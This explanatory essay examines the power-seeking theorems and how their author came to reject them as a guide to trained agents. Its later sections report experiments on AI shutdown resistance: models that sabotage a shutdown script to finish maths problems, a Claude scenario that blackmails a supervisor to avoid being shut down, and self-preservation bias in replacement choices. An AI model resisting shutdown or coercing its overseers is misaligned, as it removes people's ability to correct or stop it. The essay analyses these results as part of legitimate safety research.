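### What the theorems were cited for

In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post that accompanied the paper on optimal policies, Turner concluded that avoiding shutdown is convergently instrumental in any MDP that represents a real-world task and contains a shutdown state. In his dissertation abstract, Turner (2022) extended this to AI systems that people might want to correct after deployment. He wrote that most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation, and that since most goals conflict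 with ours, the agent "would very probably resist correction".

When their conditions hold, the theorems support the claim about deactivation. To conclude "very probably", we also have to assume that an agent is about equally likely to have any of the shuffled reward functions, which Thorstad disputes, and that an agent trained with a reward function will try to maximize it, which Turner himself later rejected.

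*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) cites the theorems in a longer argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance on a wide range of intellectual tasks. The paper argues that an AGI trained with current methods could learn to exploit its supervisors' mistakes, develop goals its designers didn't intend, and seek power to achieve them. In the last step, the theorems support the claim that many goals give a reason to seek power. The paper doesn't cite them for that step's other two claims, that training would reinforce such goals and that an AGI could gain control.

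Ngo and his co-authors begin their case for the claim about many goals with Bostrom's informal thesis and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". They then present Turner and colleagues' work as a formal statement of the thesis, mention the two extensions, and add some evidence from language models. They summarize the formal work as showing that optimal policies for random reward functions tend to move to high-power states in a wide class of environments. This is a little loose, because the option that leaves the most outcomes open need not be optimal for most reward functions.

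The argument doesn't depend on the citation, because Russell's robot makes the same point. The harder premise is about the scope of an AGI's goals. Ngo and colleagues note that a coffee robot only needs to survive until it has fetched the coffee, so they are mainly concerned with goals that cover long periods and large scales. The theorems don't support this premise, since they take the discount rate γ as given. Ngo and colleagues rely instead on how trained systems generalize. For example, OpenAI trained the language model InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it also followed them in French. More advanced systems might similarly extend a goal learned on short tasks to much longer ones.

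Their main heuristic is that training tends to produce goals consistently correlated with reward, so they don't draw goals at random either. Many real-world tasks require resources, so training might repeatedly reinforce acquiring them until a system pursues them for their own sake. That system would seek power without any instrumental reasoning, and we couldn't predict this by counting the goals for which power is useful.

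Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets out the risk argument in six premises. It will become feasible to build powerful AI systems that make plans, and there will be strong incentives to do so. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in damaging ways, their power-seeking will grow until it disempowers humanity, and that will be an existential catastrophe.

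The theorems could support the step from a misaligned goal to power-seeking, but Carlsmith already takes power to be useful almost by definition, so his argument doesn't need them. Turner and Tadepalli write that they do not argue for the risks of AI power-seeking and refer readers to Carlsmith for that. They also point out that avoiding shutdown is not always bad, since we would want an aligned map-making robot to avoid being deactivated. So their theorem and Carlsmith's report are not two independent arguments for the same danger.

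### An early dispute about optimal policies

Ngo's citation is surprising because he had earlier told Turner that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. They argued about this on LessWrong before Turner extended the theorems to other decision-makers.

Ngo asked what the optimal policy for a human would be. If it is judged by reproductive success, it would be the best possible arrangement of neurons, and people with such brains would probably be born knowing an enormous amount. Describing this policy does not help predict what actual people do.

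Turner replied that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to the optimal policy. Even if an agent never reaches that policy, he argued, anyone who thinks a design is dangerous at the optimum but safe in practice should have a convincing explanation of why. He also thought that optimal agents were easier to study, and that researchers could learn from them as physicists learn from a spherical cow, then ask which differences from the real case matter.

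The appeal to convergence is weaker than it sounds because the proofs cover *tabular* algorithms, which store a separate value for each state or for each action in each state. Turner conceded that nobody uses these for real tasks. A screen with only 100 black or white pixels has more than 10³⁰ possible states, far too many to store or visit. Practical systems use a neural network to estimate values for states they have never seen, and Ngo pointed out that almost none of the interesting guarantees carry over to these systems.

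An agent that converged fully would behave optimally in every state covered by the guarantee, including those where it could avoid shutdown, whatever its inner goals were. The theorem on optimal policies would therefore apply to its behaviour. The argument from convergence fails because real training doesn't converge fully, and because people use AI systems in situations outside their training.

Ngo also denied that we have to understand optimal agents first. He knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for the video game *StarCraft*, but he could say confidently that AlphaStar, a program that plays it, would not take over the world. He compared an optimal policy to a cheat sheet, which lets someone match an expert's results in simple cases but tells us little about how experts work.

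Turner's best reply distinguished two inferences from optimal agents to real ones. If some absurdly complicated series of actions would turn an agent into a god, most optimal agents would carry it out, but it would be wrong to expect this of a real agent, which might never find the series. The inference is stronger for avoiding shutdown, because for most goals even people can think of a better plan than being switched off, and a more intelligent system should be able to as well.

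This is a good reason to think that some conclusions about optimal agents carry over to merely competent ones. But it leaves the theorem with a small role. If people can see that staying on is better for a given goal, they don't need a proof about that goal's optimal policy. The theorem adds only the claim that staying on is better for most goals, and whether that is true depends on which goals we count.

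Ngo ended with two further objections. The first was that instrumental convergence is about what an agent does after training to pursue the goals it has learned, not how it increases its reward during training. The second was that the goals an agent might learn could be very different from the space of reward functions. If neural networks easily learned to follow rules but struggled to plan towards outcomes, agents trained on almost any reward function could do well without developing instrumental goals. Turner agreed that this was important but remained "highly skeptical" that the idealized theory made people worse at reasoning about real agents.

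Turner later added a note to the exchange, saying that Ngo had been very right about optimal policies and that ignoring him was "a serious error" that made Turner's own work much less impactful.

### Why reward need not become the goal

Turner gave his reason in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). A reward affects how training changes a network, but the trained network need not represent the reward or try to get more of it.

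A simplified version of a common training method shows how this can be. Suppose the robot on the landing chooses the library with probability p, and a single number θ in its network determines p. Each time it chooses the library, the training program adjusts θ:

change in θ = learning rate × reward × (1 − p)

If p is 50% and the learning rate is 0.1, a reward of 1 raises θ by 0.05, and the robot's chance of choosing the library next time rises to about 51.2%. A reward of 2 raises θ by 0.1 and the chance to about 52.5%. A reward of 0 changes nothing. The reward has determined the size of the adjustment, and the network retains only the new value of θ. The robot is now more likely to go to the library, but nothing in this calculation requires it to want a reward. (Practical methods usually replace the reward with an estimate of how much better the result was than expected.)

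Suppose the workshop gives a reward of 10 and the library gives 1, but the robot starts with only a 1% chance of choosing the workshop. Each visit to the library makes the next one more likely, so the chance that the robot never tries the workshop in 100 attempts is at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it never tries the workshop, the workshop's reward has no effect on its training, and the trained robot almost always goes to the library even though the optimal policy is to go to the workshop.

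That robot falls short of the optimum because it explored too little. But an agent can also earn all the available reward in training and still learn something else, like the CoinRun agents that ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin. Theorems about policies that are optimal for a reward function can mislead us about both kinds of agent. Better exploration would fix the robot's problem, but not necessarily that of the CoinRun agents.

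Turner thinks the terminology encouraged his mistake. Papers on reinforcement learning routinely say that the goal is to train an agent to maximize reward. He guesses that this phrase comes from control theorists in the 1950s, who reasonably spoke of minimizing cost in their own problems. He suggests that researchers would have been less likely to assume that AI systems want the training signal if they had used a neutral word for it.

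### How his judgment of the theorems changed

In 2022, Turner held both views at once. He claimed in his dissertation that an agent would very probably resist correction. But he and Tadepalli cited "Reward is not the optimization target" in the first footnote of their paper on retargetability, and explained there that they used "reward function" loosely to mean a trained agent's goals.

On 16 May 2023, Turner put a warning at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He called the post beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims and "practically irrelevant to alignment". He said its picture of reward was "cripplingly unrealistic", and expected the post to harm readers' intuitions unless they had already understood his later argument. He was less critical of the retargetability paper, which he said had moved away from optimal policies and treated reward functions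 more realistically.

Turner was harsher in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (March 2024), where he wrote that the idea of reward-maximizing agents had led him to misdirect thousands of hours to proving power-seeking theorems. In a footnote, he joked that he was "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" because he had written two papers on them, the one on optimal policies and the one on retargetability. He had treated the retargetability paper more favourably ten months earlier.

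The post mainly criticizes the counting argument for scheming, as applied to the ordinary training of language models. Turner didn't conclude that AI is safe, and his remaining worries don't depend on a theorem about most reward functions. He worried that people would deliberately turn AI models into autonomous agents, that competition would push companies to automate their decisions, that states would misuse AI, and that power could become concentrated in opaque systems and among their owners.

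### What he still accepts

Turner no longer endorses using the theorems to predict how agents trained by reinforcement learning will behave, but he stands by the proofs. In his note on the exchange with Ngo, he also writes that the theorems have interesting implications for "internal utility functions over an internal planning ontology". A planning ontology is the set of categories a system uses to plan. For example, a robot's camera may record thousands of pixels while its planner distinguishes only rooms.

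On this reading, the states in the theorem are the ones the agent represents, and the reward function is whatever it uses to compare them. The far-sighted robot that could end up off, in the library or in the workshop should stay on in 2/3 of the ways of assigning three different values to those outcomes. If it doesn't know about the workshop, its plans can end only with it in the library or off, and the share falls to 1/2 even though the house is the same.

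This reading also helps with disputes about how to list the states. The thousand places to count sheep in Dreamland would count separately only if the agent's planner distinguished them, and they could dominate its choice only if it assigned them different values. Researchers would no longer have to decide which differences matter, because that would be a fact about the system. But they would have to discover that fact, and the theorems contain no method for doing so. Researchers would also still need a reason to treat the shuffled utility functions as equally likely.

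Some systems fit this description better than others. Ngo and colleagues describe PlaNet, an agent that learns to estimate its current state, predict where its actions lead, and predict the reward for each state. At every step, it generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts their results, and estimates their total rewards, then uses those estimates to refine its plan. If its reward model has learned to represent outcomes reliably, those outcomes are its goals, and we can ask which plans best serve them.

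This doesn't make the original interpretation correct. PlaNet chooses its plans by the reward it predicts, and those predictions may be wrong in unfamiliar places. Ngo and colleagues note that if the agent's model of reward is biased, a better model of where actions lead could even make matters worse, because the agent would plan more competently for the wrong goal. They say it is unclear which representations PlaNet learned.

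### Replies to Turner

Turner's claim that reward need not become the goal is easier to defend than the stronger claim that it won't. In 2024 he wrote that reinforcement learning had never produced an artificial system that intentionally sought to maximize reward. He acknowledged one serious counterargument, that human brains learn partly by reinforcement and people often care about something closely related to their reward signals. Artificial networks resemble brains in some respects, so they might come to care about their reward signals too.

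Others thought Turner had attacked the wrong target. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had written that reinforcement learning typically involves creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal, and Turner called this nonsense. A critic replied that Bostrom had been discussing algorithms that learn to estimate how much future reward each state or action will bring. These aim at total reward more consistently than the simple method in which a reward only scales an adjustment to the system. Another participant answered that training often uses these estimates in the same way, to scale adjustments.

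Both can be right, depending on what else the system does with the estimates. DQN, the Atari algorithm that never left the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, estimates the total future reward of each move and normally takes the move with the highest estimate. The term "reward maximizer" fits DQN more naturally than it fits the robot with a habit of going to the library. But DQN's estimates can be badly wrong for moves it has rarely tried, so it may still not behave like an agent with an optimal policy.

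In another reply, a commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* expected AI to move toward systems that combine a network with an explicit search for the best option. Some systems already do this, and train the network on the search results so that each improves the other. The commenter thought that most of the danger lay in such systems, rather than in larger versions of models that only generate text. If AI does develop this way, the theorems could become more relevant, because a system that searches for the best plan is closer to the agent they describe.

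Turner's argument leaves room for this because he excluded systems that people deliberately train to be autonomous agents. When a reader asked about training an AI for a very long time on tasks that reward only the outcome, until it learns to pursue goals in a wide variety of circumstances, he agreed that this "could be a very bad idea". He said that training for agency might well produce it, and that the agent's goals might be broad in scope, but he still didn't find it obvious that such training would lead to disaster by default.

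### Whether the doubts reach retargetability

The objection about reward is much weaker against the theorem on retargetable decision-makers. Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the policy it produces. The reward function is just a setting of that process. It has to affect what the trained agent does, but the agent doesn't have to want reward.

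Suppose that rewarding the library gives our robot a habit of taking the library door, rewarding the workshop gives it a habit of taking the workshop door, and rewarding the off state gives it a habit of pressing the switch. If we can place only one reward, two of the three placements produce a robot that stays on, and moving the reward from the off state to either room changes what the robot learns. The theorem applies even though none of these robots has reward as its goal.

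But a robot that stays on out of habit has no reason to resist an operator, so the risk argument also needs Turner and Tadepalli's speculation that different rewards would give a capable agent different internal goals. They compare this to changing a person's reward circuitry, which would presumably reinforce different activities and so change the person's priorities. This is compatible with "Reward is not the optimization target", since rewards shape the agent's goals without being goals themselves.

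Someone would still have to show that a real training process is retargetable in this way. Moving a reward between two places that an agent never visits in training has no effect on its network. Changing the rewards it does receive may alter its habits in the training environment without changing how it responds to an off switch elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable algorithms to be more retargetable, but we couldn't tell from greater ability alone which goals a given set of rewards produces.

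The joke about irrelevant counting arguments points to another weakness in both papers. Suppose training could leave the robot with any of ten habits, nine of which keep it on. Counting habits suggests a 90% chance that it stays on. But if 60% of the parameter settings that fit its training produce the habit of switching off, and training is equally likely to reach any of those settings, the chance is only 40%. Turner makes this point about scheming, and he agrees with Hubinger that nobody understands the space of parameters well enough to count parameter settings instead.

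His more favourable comment in 2023 and his dismissal in 2024 are therefore easier to reconcile than they look. The paper on retargetability corrected the picture of reward that he had come to regard as unrealistic, but it still counted every reward setting equally. Even so, "irrelevant" is too strong for the whole paper, because researchers can test whether changing an AI system's rewards changes its response to shutdown, and they can do so without deciding whether the system wants reward.

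## Experiments on trained systems

Turner and Tadepalli end their paper by predicting that sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning will tend to produce agents that seek power over the world. They don't say how advanced is sufficient, so a model that accepts shutdown today doesn't refute them. But researchers could check one implication of their theorem now. If permuting the rewards in training can redirect an agent from shutdown to any of n other outcomes, then at least n/(n + 1) of the permuted rewards should produce agents that avoid shutdown.

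### What a direct test would need

To test the theorems, researchers would have to train many agents in one environment, each on its own shuffled version of the rewards, and count how many avoid shutdown. Suppose a far-sighted robot can switch itself off or settle in any of nine rooms, and each of the ten outcomes has a different reward. The theorems' bound on the share of robots that avoid shutdown is then 90%. If the true share were 90%, the share measured in 400 robots would usually fall between 87% and 93%, so the experiment wouldn't have to be large.

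If every robot learned its optimal policy, though, the experiment would only confirm that the training worked. The off state has the highest reward in a tenth of the shuffles, so 90% of the robots would stay on. The interesting cases are those where training falls short of the optimum.

A robot that picks one of ten doors at random also stays on 90% of the time. To rule out random choice as the explanation, researchers could change the hallway so that nine doors lead to the off state and one leads to a landing with the nine rooms. A robot that picks a door at random would then stay on only 10% of the time, while 90% of the robots with well-learned goals would still stay on.

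Omohundro also expected robots to stay on, so a test of the theorems has to vary something that appears only in them, the number of distinct lasting outcomes available with the robot on and with it off. The guaranteed share of robots that stay on rises with the number of rooms. Researchers could also reverse the environment by giving the robot a single room and nine distinguishable places where it can be off. In Turner and colleagues' model, most reward functions would then favour being off. Someone who knew only the story of the chess robot would still expect it to stay on, so this version would distinguish the theorems' prediction from the intuition.

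Krakovna and Kramár's theorem needs a different test, because shuffling the rewards of places an agent never visits can't affect its training. Researchers would train many agents on the same rewards, starting from different random networks, and move them all to a new house. If nearly all of them switched themselves off there, this would count against the assumption that training picks a compatible goal at random. If nearly all stayed on, the result would be consistent with the assumption, but a shared habit of continuing to walk would explain it just as well.

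### The nearest experiments in reinforcement learning

No published study seems to have run either test. Krakovna and Kramár trained no agents, and *The Veto Variable* calls their result "analytic, not experimental". Harris and Suo solved small gridworlds for many random reward functions, but they measured the POWER of positions and didn't count how many agents avoided shutdown.

Random rewards are also awkward to train on. *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (2018) describes an attempt to train simple simulated robots on rewards that were random weightings of the features of the robot's state. Training one agent to follow 64 such rewards proved extremely difficult. Training an agent on a single reward was somewhat easier, but its behaviour was less interesting than the researchers had expected. A direct test needs only one reward per agent, but in a large environment many agents might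 still learn almost nothing. Researchers would have to exclude from the count any agent that never switched itself off only because it had not learned to reach the off switch.

The closest experiment is in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026). Its agents collect coins in gridworlds of up to 5 × 5 cells and shut down after a fixed number of steps, unless they press a button that delays the shutdown. In one example, an agent can reach a coin worth 2 without pressing the button and a coin worth 4 by pressing it. Agents that are simply rewarded for each coin have a reason to press the button.

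Cullen and colleagues compare these agents with others that get less reward for repeatedly choosing the same lifespan. This should teach an agent to choose its lifespan at random and then do as well as it can within it. They score the randomness of the choice between two lifespans from 0 to 1. Their two kinds of reinforcement learning agent averaged 0.75 and 0.77 in gridworlds they had not seen before. An agent that chose one of the two lifespans 21% of the time would score about 0.75. A language model that chose between written descriptions of such situations scored 0.96. According to a post on the work, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, agents trained this way were significantly less likely to give something up to influence when they shut down.

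This experiment shows that agents in the same gridworlds can learn to treat shutdown differently when the designers change the reward rule. It doesn't test the theorems, because every agent has the same goal of collecting coins, and nobody counted how many different goals lead to the button.

The theorems may have contributed a little to the idea behind the method. Cullen and colleagues observe that the theorems predicting shutdown resistance all assume complete preferences, which roughly means that the agent can rank any two outcomes. Their method tries to break that assumption by leaving the agent without a preference between lives of different lengths. But Omohundro's rational agent also has complete preferences, so someone could have identified the same assumption from his argument.

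The method also reduces how much the agent collects. In the example with two coins, an agent that presses the button half the time collects 3 on average, while one that always presses it collects 4. If the second coin were worth 100, the averages would be 51 and 100. Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax, and argues that we need to know how serious shutdown resistance is before we can say whether the loss is worth accepting.

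### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The results most often read as confirmation come from language models. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish their work. In the full study, as Thorstad summarises it, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that its next request for a problem would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

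The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When they were instructed to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when it was instructed to comply even if this interrupted its task, and to 2% when the instruction was given priority over all others.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* proposes a simpler explanation than a drive to survive: the instructions conflicted. The user had asked the model both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent this, without saying which mattered more. The DeepMind researchers rebuilt the environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions. The table gives the share of runs in which the model complied with the shutdown at once.

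| Condition | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown may come and that the model must allow it | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown takes precedence over the task | 100% |
| The same statement, plus news that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes only after the task | 100% |

The 7% compliance rate makes the original behaviour look worse than it was. A run counted as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem, so the other 93% includes runs in which it tried to submit its answers early or save its work. In a third of those runs, the written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. One of the investigators compared the situation to an escape room, where a player told that taking a key will end the game may assume that this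 is the real challenge.

With the clearer instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also each complied in all 500 runs. This is good evidence about those three models, although zero failures in 500 runs would be unsurprising even if the true failure rate were about half a percent. The researchers did not test Grok 4, which kept resisting longest in Schlatter and colleagues' study. They also found that Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than their own, and they don't claim their wording would work elsewhere.

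The theorems were not needed to predict any of this. They concern most of the goals in an orbit, whereas these models had one known goal, and a model obviously can't finish a maths test after it has been switched off. Omohundro's chess robot is the same case. When shutdown came after the task, all three models complied every time. This counts slightly against using the theorems to predict what trained models want, because if training had given the models some arbitrary lasting goal of the kind the theorems count, finishing the maths problems would not have removed their reason to stay on. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge that the models might still have such a goal but care more about instructions.

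Commenters on the DeepMind post disagree about what the tests were supposed to show. One side distinguishes *narrow* instrumental convergence, where a model avoids shutdown because it would interrupt the current task, from a *general* tendency to preserve itself that it learns in training and carries between conversations. On this view, the maths tests are evidence only of the narrow kind, which is less worrying because users can add a rule that shutdown comes first. The other side replies that a model needs no lasting goal, because if it gets a new one in every conversation and works out each time that staying on would help, it will resist shutdown for nearly all of them.

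That reply is close to the theorems' content, and it suggests a setting where they might fit better. When goals come from prompts, developers can look at what users ask for instead of guessing how training distributes goals, and they don't have to give every shuffled goal equal weight. But the same prompts usually also include an instruction to obey the user, which no shuffled reward function contains. The disagreement is then about whether such instructions will keep working as models get better at long tasks, which the theorems don't address.

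Anthropic's blackmail experiment has a similar weakness as evidence for the theorems. As Thorstad describes it, Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. One commenter on the DeepMind post took the experiment to show that models resist shutdown even without a specific goal. If so, it is better evidence of a general tendency than the maths tests are. But the scenario offers one obvious way to avoid shutdown, and a model that has learned from human writing may be continuing the story in a familiar way.

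### How far prompts change the results

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) comes closer to Turner and Tadepalli's concern with training by comparing the instrumental goals of language models trained by reinforcement learning with those of models trained on human feedback. The cause of any difference would be hard to identify, because the models differ in more than their rewards and training on human feedback usually involves reinforcement learning as well. The theorem concerns the effect of permuting the rewards within a single training process, so a difference between two processes would neither confirm nor refute it. Omohundro would also expect more instrumental behaviour from a system trained more strongly towards goals.

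*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) measured how much a short addition to the prompt changes a model's answers on InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios about such things as evading shutdown, self-replication and deception. One version of the addition encouraged the model to finish its objective without interruption and keep control of the resources it needed. The other told it to be transparent and accept human overrides. Another language model judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed instrumental behaviour.

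| Qwen3 model | Prompt encourages it | Prompt forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.91% | 23.53% |
| 4B Instruct | 71.83% | 4.23% |
| 4B Thinking | 81.69% | 9.86% |
| 30B Base | 60.00% | 25.35% |
| 30B Instruct | 81.69% | 2.82% |
| 30B Thinking | 73.24% | 4.23% |

(The figures for the 30B Instruct model correspond to 58 and 2 out of 71 answers, so a few scenarios seem to be missing from the count.)

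The base models, which have had no training in following instructions, respond much less to the change of prompt than the others. Training history probably explains this, since learning to follow instructions makes a model easier to steer in either direction. Hoscilowicz also found that the larger Instruct and Thinking models obeyed the prohibition at least as well as the smaller ones, but the differences are too small to mean much with so few scenarios.

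Turner and Tadepalli might call these models highly retargetable, since a sentence or two in the prompt can redirect them. But the two prompts more or less ask for the behaviour that the judge looks for, so the result shows that the models follow instructions, not that they tend towards this behaviour across goals. Without a neutral prompt for comparison, we can't tell how often the models would propose such things unasked.

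Researchers could easily use prompts to run something closer to the direct test. They could assign points to the off state and the nine rooms in every possible order and ask a model which place it would choose. A model that followed the points perfectly would choose a room 90% of the time, for the same arithmetical reason as a perfectly trained robot, so the result would show only that the model can read a list of numbers.

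### The same request to seven models

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on more ordinary work. They inserted a request to stop into recordings of programming tasks and let the model check whether the request came from its authorized operator. They ran 63,000 tests, using seven models and six kinds of request placed at different points in 150 tasks or recorded sessions. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on a set of programming problems (SWE-bench Verified), 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2) and 1.4% on sessions recorded with real developers (SWE-chat).

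In the developer sessions, every model received the same history and the same requests. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 6.1% of cases, while four other models always complied. The models had the same options, so the number of options can't explain the difference. Training is the obvious candidate explanation, but the experiment doesn't show which part of it mattered.

The results don't show a simple relation between ability and resistance either. Among Palisade's thirteen models, the most capable resisted most. In these results, the highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen on the command-line tasks, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%. Turner and Tadepalli expected more advanced training to be more retargetable, but developers can use that flexibility to teach a model to stop when asked.

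Unfinished work seems to make non-compliance more likely. All three sets of tasks had their lowest rate of non-compliance when the request said that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the model's changes. Continuing then achieves nothing, so both Omohundro and the DeepMind researchers would predict less resistance. The theorems don't help explain this difference, because the comparison changes the goal and not the number of outcomes.

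Some models kept going after they had confirmed that the request was genuine. This happened in 60.8% of the non-compliant cases in the developer sessions, or a little under 1% of all the tests there. So doubt about who sent the request can't fully explain the non-compliance. Kimi K3, for instance, verified one request and then asked for a delay because its fix was complete but not yet submitted. But in almost a fifth of the non-compliant cases from those sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing, which looks more like confusion than resistance.

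Doubt about whether a shutdown request is genuine accounts for another part of the non-compliance. When Biyani and colleagues removed the means of checking requests, Qwen's non-compliance rate on the command-line tasks rose from 11.7% to 47.5%, and Fable 5's from 0% to 23.0%. They also planted fake shutdown requests in files that the models read during their work. Qwen ignored all 32 fakes and Fable 5 ignored 31, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely disobeyed a genuine request, stopped for 26. A model that keeps working after an unverified message may be guarding against a trick, so the number of models that keep working doesn't show how many seek power.

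Biyani and colleagues cite the power-seeking theorems among the reasons to expect resistance, but they acknowledge that their method reveals little about the question the theorems raise. All the goals in their tests come from the prompt, so the results don't show how a model would act on a goal it had acquired in training. The tests would also give a perfect score to a model that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop.

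### Signs of training history

Some experiments look more directly for a preference that the model already has. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarizes a 2023 questionnaire study of language models by Perez and colleagues. Models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown, and larger models expressed a stronger preference for preserving their goals. The first finding depends on the amount of training, which is not part of the chess robot example or a count of reward functions. It is also based on models' written answers, and human feedback changes how a model describes itself as well as what it does.

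*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a better control. A model receives performance figures for a system in use and a possible replacement, and has to choose between them. It chooses once in the role of the current system, once in the role of the replacement, and once as a neutral party with no stake in the outcome. Because the figures stay the same, they can't explain a choice that changes with the role. This swap resembles the ones in the proofs, but it changes the model's role and not its goals, so it measures a bias in one model rather than the share of goals that favor power-seeking.

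The same paper on Qwen3.5-0.8B mentions work by Potter and colleagues in which models sometimes also acted to preserve another model. The usual argument for self-preservation doesn't predict this unless the other model is useful for the task, and the theorems don't predict it either. Habits learned from human writing about loyalty seem at least as likely a cause.

A more informative experiment would train the goal into the model instead of stating it in the prompt. One commenter on the DeepMind post suggested testing a conflict between shutdown and a drive created by fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model), and one of the investigators expected stronger resistance in that case. To test the theorems, researchers would have to fine-tune many copies of the same model on permuted rewards, then ask each copy to shut down without mentioning a task. They would also have to vary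 how many distinct outcomes each copy could reach by staying on, because Omohundro's argument would otherwise imply the same result.
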